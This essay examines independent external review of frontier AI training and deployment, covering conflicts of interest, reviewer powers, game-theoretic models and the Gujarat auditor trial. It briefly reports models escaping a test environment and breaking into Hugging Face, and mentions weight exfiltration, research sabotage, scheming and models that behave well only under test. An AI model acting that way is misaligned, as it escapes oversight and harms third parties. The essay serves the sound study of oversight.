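# Independent external review of hazardous training and deployment of frontier AI

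## What external review is, and how the reviewed come to sit on the reviewing body

In external review of AI, people outside a developer's chain of command examine its risky activities. The developer may be a company or a state body, and the activity may be training a model, testing it, using it in-house or releasing it to the public. Other industries that can endanger bystanders have long had similar review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that in the United States, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts. AI developers face far less scrutiny. Most of what outsiders know about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it, and outsiders who get a closer look usually need that company's permission. A developer may also sit on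 the body that reviews it, pay that body, choose its members or decide what they see.

### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as near that level if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The paper uses capability rather than computing power or spending because risk follows capability more directly. As the best models improve, a model can stop qualifying without having changed.

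A hazardous run is a training run or test that could itself cause serious harm before any public release. The standard example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of those models was still in testing, according to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

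Internal deployment means making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper separate this from development, when engineers are still building the system and nobody relies on it for work. Unlike outside customers, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request, and a company may let such a system edit the company's code or launch new training runs.

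The body that carries out an external review can be a committee, an agency, an auditor or an evaluator. Its work ranges from measuring what a model can do to checking whether a particular claim by the developer is true. A company's own audit department does not count as external, even if the company calls it independent. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for a rigorous examination against set standards, with deep access to non-public information. They concede that frontier AI auditing in that sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

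### Why a check before release comes too late

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, argued that safety policies built around testing before release, as many AI companies' were, do not fit AI. Crash-testing cars and checking toys for choking hazards before sale makes sense because the customer is the person mainly at risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three dangers that exist before release. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Employees may secretly misuse the model. The model may also act on its own in pursuit of goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights off the company's hardware, possibly during training.

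The post's best point, made in a footnote, is that stopping a training run does not end the danger of theft, because the weights still exist. By contrast, a company can end the danger from outside users by withdrawing the model, and the danger from its own staff by cutting off their access. METR considered tests before release probably necessary but not sufficient. It also wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle, and at the very least to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use.

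When METR published this, much of the argument rested on what could happen. The Hugging Face break-in later provided a real case, which showed that a test can harm a third party. The case is imperfect because another of the models involved was already on the market. A review held just before the unreleased model's launch would have come after the harm.

There is also an economic reason to expect more of the risk to come from AI systems used inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are the scarcest labour an AI company has. A model that can do part of their work gives its owner a lead over competitors, so the owner may prefer not to share the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) therefore expect developers to use their most capable systems internally first, and never to release some of them.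 Kwon and Casper add that these systems help to build the next public ones, so decisions about internal use affect which systems the public later gets.

The law only partly covers internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. That reading helps a regulator who already knows what to ask about. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, do mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that they require summaries from the developer and set up no independent way to verify them. To oversee internal use, regulators therefore need information that only oversight could compel developers to provide.

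### When a reviewer can step in

A reviewer who comes in earlier can change more but has less evidence. Before a training run there is no model to examine, only a plan for the computing power, data and security, and a forecast of the resulting model. The reviewer can still change any part of the plan, including whether the run goes ahead. But a forecast is a weak basis for refusing an expensive project, and the developer employs the people best placed to make the forecast.

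Once the run has started, reviewers can test intermediate versions, check that the test environment is sealed, and ask for a pause or tighter controls. Brundage and colleagues include training runs among the events that can trigger a separate review. A review at this stage may come too late to prevent a dangerous model from existing, since an intermediate version can already be dangerous.

Review before internal use is mostly about who may use the model, what it can change, and who monitors it. Stix and colleagues want developers to test for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend) before staff get access. They also propose access levels based on need, and a written account of the system for cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Such tests are hard to time because internal systems have no launch date, and engineers keep retraining them and connecting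 them to other systems, so a clean result can be out of date within days. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by testing the safeguards instead of the model. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Review before release is the most familiar kind. A reviewer can still get the developer to add safeguards, narrow access or postpone the launch. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government testing institutes have found problems that developers then fixed. By this stage, though, the developer has paid for the training and wants to sell the model. The tests are also weaker than they look, because it is very difficult to learn much from the results beyond the settings tested, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit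 Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

After an incident, the reviewer can find out what happened, press for the model's withdrawal and change the conditions for the next run, though it cannot undo the harm. It also has better evidence than at any earlier point, because the incident has shown that the failure is possible.

### The powers to see, advise, publish and stop

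A well-timed review achieves little if the reviewing body has no power to act on the findings. It is useful to distinguish four powers, because laws and contracts often grant one without the others.

A review body's power of access covers documents, staff and the model itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let officials demand code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper read the bill as allowing enforcement only when a developer releases a system externally, so officials could inspect a dangerous internal system but would have no power under the bill to halt it.

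An advisory body can recommend changes, but the developer decides what to do with them. In 2025 METR made recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and later published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing this matters because a developer can ignore private advice without consequence.

Reviewers may be allowed to publish all or only part of what they find. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. To give auditors leverage for access, they also say an auditor's findings should count it against a company if it withholds evidence without a good reason, as established auditing standards already provide.

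Drug regulators can block a drug, so the company does not have the final say on whether its trial results are good enough. No outside body had comparable power over the AI tests of summer 2026. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had kept quiet about their incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them or required disclosure. Powers to do so would be more modest than a veto. But a veto alone would achieve little, because a body that can stop a run but cannot monitor it must wait for the developer to report the reason for stopping.

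### Five ways for the reviewed to be represented

An interested member is someone on a reviewing body who gains or loses by its decision on the case in hand. The most obvious example is a company with a seat and a vote on the body that reviews it. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) disclosed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a standards body without government oversight, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for tests before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The membership rules were still undecided, so it was not yet known who would vote. If the founding companies do, each will vote on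 the tests that its own models have to pass.

A developer can also choose the reviewing body's members without joining it. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

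AI developers may also pay for their own review. Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's offices and systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two firms already run a joint business group. There is a practical case for industry funding. The planned standards body grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as expecting most of its funding to come from industry, because it will need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power.

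Developers supply people and expertise as well as money. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Paul Christiano is being considered as a possible scientific adviser to the same body, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the US government's testing centre. He would bring rare knowledge, but he would also have a tie to one of the companies under review.

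The fifth way is control of information, which requires no seat, appointment or fee. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, based on about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR accepts no compensation for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could convey its more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but accepted that the cuts make its work harder to check. He attributed them to commercial sensitivity and the danger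 of giving others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is serious, but readers can't tell which one explains a given cut.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent in fact if the interests of those it reviews do not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew its ties would have no reason to suspect such influence. An auditor who owns shares in a developer may report honestly and still not be believed. An evaluator with no financial tie to the developer may soften a finding, without anyone outside knowing, to keep its access to the next model.

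Rules mostly act on appearance, since ties are visible and motives are not. Other kinds of auditor watch how much of their income comes from one client, typically against a limit of 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below that, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. A fee that does not depend on the result is not enough for them, because the auditor may still believe that future work depends on a pleasing one. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the design too.)

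The central difficulty with stricter rules is that the people who know most about the hazard usually have an interest in the result. Many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and those who leave a private company cannot easily sell their shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all these experts may leave too few qualified auditors. Freedman and Hadfield are more hopeful. They agree that most of the expertise is inside the companies, but they think that existing evaluators, security firms and audit firms already have much of what is needed, and that what is missing is a system that rewards independent work.

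Their optimism is better justified for outside evaluators' skill than for their access. Even a highly skilled outsider knows little about an unreleased model until the developer grants access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes rigorous external evaluation as limited to a handful of well-resourced organisations and often dependent on privileged access to the system. An evaluator who starts with no stake in the developer can therefore acquire one by doing the work.

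Brundage and colleagues propose a partial solution to the staffing problem. Recent employees of a developer could join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such tie. They admit that the lead auditor might lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. As a safeguard, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

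## What theory predicts when reviewers have an interest in the outcome

### The rule against judging one's own cause

Seating a developer on the body that reviews it conflicts with an old legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause (*nemo iudex in sua causa*). The maxim goes back to the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law. Orth (2023), in a law-review article, reports that scholars still agree that the rule of law requires an impartial judge.

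The rule that nobody should judge their own case rests partly on accuracy and partly on fairness. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) quotes a 1651 passage in which Thomas Hobbes made both arguments. Hobbes argued that everyone presumably acts for their own benefit, so nobody is fit to arbitrate their own dispute, and that even if somebody were fit, fairness would entitle the other side to judge it too. He added that a judge who stands to gain from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe, and nobody has to trust them.

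Courts have not consistently applied the rule that no one should judge their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke objected to a college of physicians that could fine or imprison unlicensed practitioners, because its officers were both judges and parties. The college also kept part of the fines. In 1975 the US Supreme Court considered a state medical board that investigated doctors, had charges brought against them and then decided the cases. The Court let the board continue, reasoning that a ban on combining these functions would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

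Vermeule concludes from cases like these that the maxim is a "misleading half-truth". He would first ask whether anyone impartial is available. Whoever has final authority over a question also decides the limits of their own power, and politicians who set up a neutral commission can rig or undo it. In 2011, for example, Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts. If an impartial judge is available, Vermeule would then ask what would be lost by requiring impartiality, since the best-informed people often have a stake.

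His argument supports self-review by AI developers less than it seems to. Most of the officials he describes who judge their own cases answer to voters, courts or rival branches of government, and he says the value of an extra precaution depends on the protections already in place. Few such protections constrain AI developers, so an extra one is worth more.

### What a biased expert can credibly report

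Suppose the developer has no vote and only advises. The reviewing body still has to decide how much of the advice to believe. Economists usually start from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, who modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender reports only a broad range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.)

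In a simple model, a planned run's safety is a number *m* between 0 and 1, and the reviewer initially considers every value equally likely. The developer knows *m* and sends a report that nobody can check and that doesn't itself change either side's loss. The reviewer then chooses a level of permission *y*. The reviewer's loss is (*y* − *m*)², so it wants permission to match safety exactly. The developer's loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², so it wants the reviewer to treat the run as safer than it is by an amount *b*.

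Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the reviewer believed them, a developer with *b* = 0.05 and a true safety of 0.60 would report 0.65. The reviewer would learn to discount the reports, and the developer would inflate them further. Broad categories can be credible, provided that a developer on the boundary between two of them gains nothing by choosing the higher one. That condition makes each category wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has width *w*, *N* categories fill the scale when *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* categories are credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

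With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the developer can credibly use at most three. The lowest category runs from 0 to 0.133, the middle one from 0.133 to 0.467, and the top one from 0.467 to 1. A reviewer who receives a report in the top category learns only that the run is between slightly under half safe and perfectly safe. Warnings are much more precise than reassurances, because the lowest category is a quarter as wide as the top one. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly use even two messages, and the reviewer learns nothing.

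These results overstate how informative a real developer's report would be in one respect. In the model, the developer knows how safe the run is, but a real developer has only a forecast before training. The reviewer in the model also knows the developer's bias, *b*, whereas nobody outside an AI company can say how much its commercial hopes influence its reports.

Developers have more reason to disclose their results if the reviewer can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable messages with a line of work, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In that setting, a developer with an excellent result will prove it. The reviewer infers that silent developers did worse, so the best of the silent ones has reason to disclose too, and the process continues until silence implies the worst result.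 This argument holds only if the reviewer knows what evidence exists and has no innocent explanation for its absence, and security redactions provide such an explanation.

### Asking a second expert

A reviewing body might also ask a second developer to comment on the first. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who hears two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

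Whether two AI companies share a bias depends on what they are asked. A company asked whether a rival's particular run is safe may gain from delay and will look for faults. But it has much the same bias as the rival when asked whether that kind of training is dangerous in general, because the answer will govern its own next run. A body that takes advice from companies should therefore expect their comments on each other's cases to be more useful than their joint advice on standards.

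Whether opposed experts help also depends on who makes the decision. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that when a decision-maker delegates to experts, a second expert can help even if their bias is as large as the first expert's or larger. In that model, the decision-maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. Choosing opposed experts is thus a good rule for a panel that hears arguments and then decides for itself, but a doubtful one for a panel that delegates the decision.

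### Collusion between the reviewer and the reviewed

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses organisations with three levels: a principal who wants the work done properly, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. The supervisor cannot forge proof but can suppress it and claim to have found nothing.

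An agent will pay a supervisor to stay silent about a damaging finding, up to the amount that the silence is worth to the agent. The principal has to prevent this deal by making reporting at least as rewarding for the supervisor. Suppose that a damaging finding would cost a developer $50 million in delay. A reviewer on a flat fee of $1 million gains nothing by reporting it, and the developer can afford to offer far more than the fee for silence. The developer could also offer more work or early access to the next model instead of cash. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the organisation.

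*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a form of collusion in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. In the model, the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is cheap and likely to find something, but tests of frontier models often meet neither condition. Looking less hard is also difficult to punish, because a reviewer who never ran a test has no suppressed result for anyone to discover.

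Tirole's remedy requires a principal who writes the supervisor's contract, and in AI there is often no such principal. The public bears the risk, but the developer usually decides whether to give the reviewer access and sometimes pays the fee, so the party under supervision sets the supervisor's rewards. Alexander Hamilton made the point in a debate about legislators' salaries at the convention that drafted the US constitution: "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Economists have since tested the idea on working auditors.

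### A committee of five

Bias also matters when members simply vote. Suppose a committee of five approves runs by majority. Two members have an interest in the outcome and always approve. The other three judge honestly, but each independently misjudges one run in five, whether it is dangerous or safe.

The two interested members vote to approve a dangerous run, so it passes if at least one of the three honest members makes a mistake. Each honest member is right with probability 0.8, so all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the run passes with probability 0.488. If the interested members withdraw and approval takes two votes out of three, the run passes only if at least two honest members make a mistake, and the probability falls to 0.104. If all three must approve, it falls to 0.008.

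| Voting rule | Chance of passing a dangerous run | Chance of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| All five vote, three approvals needed | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| Interested members withdraw, two approvals of three needed | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Interested members withdraw, three approvals of three needed | 0.008 | 0.488 |

The unanimous panel almost never passes a dangerous run, but it refuses nearly half of the safe ones. The best rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much worse it is to pass one than to refuse a safe one. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, recusal beats the full committee when passing a dangerous run is more than about 25 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Unanimity beats the two-of-three rule only when passing a dangerous run is at least about 400 times as bad. Either ratio is plausible for a run that might cause a catastrophe, but unanimity would be hard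 to defend for a routine experiment.

Two certain votes in favour reduce the number of other votes needed for approval, so a committee can offset them without removing anybody. If approval takes four votes of five, a dangerous run again needs two honest members to make a mistake, and it passes with probability 0.104. Applying Hobbes's point about fairness gives the same probability. If the committee adds two members who always refuse, perhaps speaking for people whom the run could harm, and requires four votes of seven, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of the three honest members.

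This equivalence holds only if the interested members do nothing except vote. In practice they also brief their colleagues, frame the question and explain the technical evidence. If they are recused only from the vote, they keep that influence.

### Members who review one another in turn

Members with a stake in the outcome may approve everything for reasons other than loyalty to their own employer. If every developer on a committee will come up for review, each has a reason to go easy on the others and hope for the same treatment.

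Suppose two developers take turns reviewing each other's runs, and one refusal permanently ends any leniency between them. A reviewer that passes a doubtful run bears *h*, its own share of the expected harm. Having its own next run passed is worth *g*, which it multiplies by a factor *δ* below 1 because that benefit comes later. The reviewer gains from leniency whenever *δg* is greater than *h*. Most of the harm from a dangerous run would fall on people outside the committee, so *h* is small and the condition is easy to meet. This requires no explicit deal, because a developer may notice that a strict precedent would apply to its own next model.

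Vermeule describes a case in which taking turns works better. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments there is no referee, and each player calls the balls that land on their own side. A player who cheats can expect the opponent to cheat back, which encourages fair calls. This deterrent is weaker in safety review because a lenient review mainly hurts outsiders, who never get a turn as reviewer and so cannot retaliate in the same way. Even in tennis, Vermeule notes, self-serving calls increase as the match nears its end and there is less future cooperation to protect.

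Rivalry can reverse the incentive to be lenient. If blocking a competitor's run is worth *r* to the reviewer, leniency is the better choice only while *δg* exceeds *h* + *r*. With *g* = 100, *δ* = 0.8 and *h* = 5, a developer stays lenient until the gain from delaying its rival exceeds 75. The gain could be that large in a race for a decisive lead, where the next turn matters little to whoever loses this one.

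Rivals are not a reliable source of protection for the public. A developer that votes against a rival's training run in order to win a race has as much reason to block a safe run as a dangerous one. Vermeule doubts that competition reliably produces good decisions even among the branches of government, where Madison hoped ambition would check ambition. Rivals are more useful as critics who must show their evidence than as voters who need only say no. Secret ballots would make favours harder to trade, but they would also hide each vote from the public.

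### The case for giving developers seats

The best argument for including developers is that they know the most. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this can even justify letting the developer decide. With *b* = 0.05, a reviewer who relies on the three credible messages has an average squared error of about 0.016. A developer free to choose would set permission 0.05 too high every time, but because it would use everything it knows, its squared error would be only 0.0025. Once *b* passes about 0.29, the reviewer does better by ignoring the developer and guessing.

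This result depends heavily on the loss function, which treats too much caution and too much permission as equally bad, even though they are not equally bad for a dangerous training run. The model also leaves out the possibility that a large prize raises *b* in the cases where a mistake would be worst.

Suppose the two interested members of the five-member committee keep their votes but use their expertise to teach the other three to judge better. To bring the chance of passing a dangerous run back down to 0.104, they would have to cut their colleagues' error rate from 20 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. If they could do that, they should teach without voting, which would lower the chance to about 0.004. Expertise is therefore a much better reason to have them advise the committee than to give them a vote.

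The objection about consent is harder to answer, because a voluntary body reviews only the developers that agree to join. Developers may refuse to join a body that they cannot influence, and those with the most to hide may be the most likely to refuse. In the example, the full committee stops 51.2 per cent of the dangerous runs it reviews, and the two-of-three panel stops 89.6 per cent. But if the stricter panel reviewed fewer than about 57 per cent of the dangerous runs that the full committee would have reviewed, it would stop fewer overall.

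A similar trade-off applies to compliance. A reviewer's refusal protects nobody if the developer goes ahead anyway, and a company that helped write the rules has less excuse for breaking them. But good compliance is weak evidence of good rules, because members who draft their own obligations may choose ones they already meet. A government that can compel developers to submit to review and obey the decision has much less need to offer them votes in exchange for cooperation.

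Vermeule adds that people with a stake in a question put effort into it, while neutral officials might neglect it. This supports giving seats to interested parties in general, including the people a dangerous training run could harm.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

The committee's low figures under recusal come from multiplying error rates, which is valid only if the members' mistakes are independent. Independence is the least believable assumption in the example when applied to AI. Reviewers draw on a small pool of specialists and often rely on the developer for access and background information. If the developer leaves a dangerous capability out of its briefing, everyone who relies on the briefing may miss it. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could mislead every reviewer who ran that test.

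Suppose that in one dangerous case out of ten, all three honest members miss the problem for the same reason. In the remaining cases they err independently, at a rate that keeps each member's overall error at 20 per cent. The unanimous panel then passes a dangerous run with probability 0.101, more than twelve times the original 0.008. The two-of-three panel goes from 0.104 to 0.131. With the interested members voting, the probability falls from 0.488 to 0.368, because the honest members' mistakes overlap more and so there are fewer cases in which at least one of them errs.

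Recusal still helps, then, but most of the extra safety from unanimity disappears, and the unanimous panel still refuses about 37 per cent of safe runs if reviewers' mistakes about safe runs overlap in the same way. The 20 per cent figure is invented. Measuring a review panel's real error rate would require a good number of cases in which the truth came out later.

Adding reviewers would not help if they all missed the same dangers. Suppose a panel of thirty must approve each run unanimously, but every member relies on the same briefing, which misses the danger in one dangerous run in ten. The panel would still approve those runs. A single member who examined the system with different tests, without relying on the developer's account, could do more to catch them than the other twenty-nine.

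## Experiments on reviewers who are chosen or paid by those they review

Theory predicts that reviewers will be lenient with whoever controls their income. None of the research in this section involved AI. The best test was a trial at factories in western India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, then sent other teams to measure the pollution again. The trial left open whether reviewers can become biased without meaning to, and laboratory experiments help answer that. Studies of bond ratings and factory inspections cover many more cases but are weaker evidence about causes.

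### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state pollution regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative.

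The court that created the scheme had anticipated the conflict of interest. It barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and made teams renew their certificates every two years. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose the right to work. Even so, plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave most reports only a cursory look.

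The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them, picked at random, used a new audit system while the other 240 stayed under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough for real measurements and a modest profit.

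The researchers also had staff from engineering colleges check one in five of the auditors' readings. The staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutant at the same place. The colleges belonged to a different class of auditor and could not compete to audit these plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

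### What the reform changed

Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked plants under the old system too, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limits, but the back-checks put the true figure at 56 per cent.

For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had apparently skipped the work even where an accurate reading would have made the plant look better.

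The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The gap between the compliance rates in the audits and in the back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-check readings, so some cheating, or at least guessing, continued.

Better auditors might have joined the new system, but this does not explain the result. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. (When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings directly with back-checks, they had far fewer data, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant.)

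Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

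The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or had their utilities cut off in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants less than one and a half times over. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from an accurate report, and they were the ones that cleaned up.

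Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Why the trial cannot show which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all four of its parts: random assignment, central payment at a fixed rate, back-checks and accuracy bonuses. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups, leaving about 30 plants in each.

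The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks give weak incentives if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

Two comparisons suggest that the bonuses and the back-checks may each have made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after the researchers made surprise back-checks at plants they had audited. Neither comparison was randomised, and anything else that changed at the new year could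 have caused the jump.

The trial provides no such clue about the separate effects of random assignment and central payment, the parts that deal most directly with a conflict of interest. A government that adopted only one of them could not promise the Gujarat results. The trial supports adopting all the reforms together, including the checks on the auditors.

### Bias without fraud

Many of the Gujarat auditors were probably making up numbers, a deliberate act that better incentives can deter. Reviewers who do all the work may still favour a client when a judgement is close. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) looked for this bias in three experiments.

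The first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, though nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five made-up cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors "hired" by the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

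That difference is fairly small, but a few words on a page produced it, with no real client and no money at stake. The participants also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The evidence on valuations is less clear. Company auditors put more favourable values on the accounts, but Moore and colleagues report the difference as not significant, and the printed test statistic does not match the printed *p*-value.

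For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and on two campuses. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a panel of experts' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents' valuations averaged $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million. The buyers' agents were therefore $4.2 million below the experts on average, but when asked how much their role had biased them, they guessed about $130,000.

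Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The form of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, but there were only about nine agents for each combination of pay and role, so the experiment could have missed an effect. The stronger result is that agents on a flat fee were biased too, although they earned nothing by favouring their side and could have earned more by being accurate.

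In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients appeared less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the allegiance may be the only way to remove the conflict. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the agents had to act as advocates before they acted as judges, which a safety reviewer should never have to do, and nobody risked punishment for a false answer. In Gujarat, checks and pay did change what auditors reported, but they were measuring physical quantities against fixed limits. A flat fee or a bonus is likely to help less when the question calls for judgement and the reviewer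 sincerely believes the biased answer.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Reviewing bodies often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it, which is easy and doesn't require anyone to step down. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosure can backfire. People who learn that an adviser has a conflict generally discount the advice too little. The adviser may also exaggerate more, partly to offset the expected discount and partly because exaggeration seems morally acceptable once people have been warned.

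Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave readers worse informed even if they partly adjust for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer privately rates a training run's risk at 50 out of 100 but reports 40 to please the developer. If the reviewer has to disclose that the developer is paying, it may report 25, expecting readers to add 15. Readers who add only 5 will believe the risk is 30, which is further from the reviewer's own rating of 50 than the 40 they would have believed without the disclosure.

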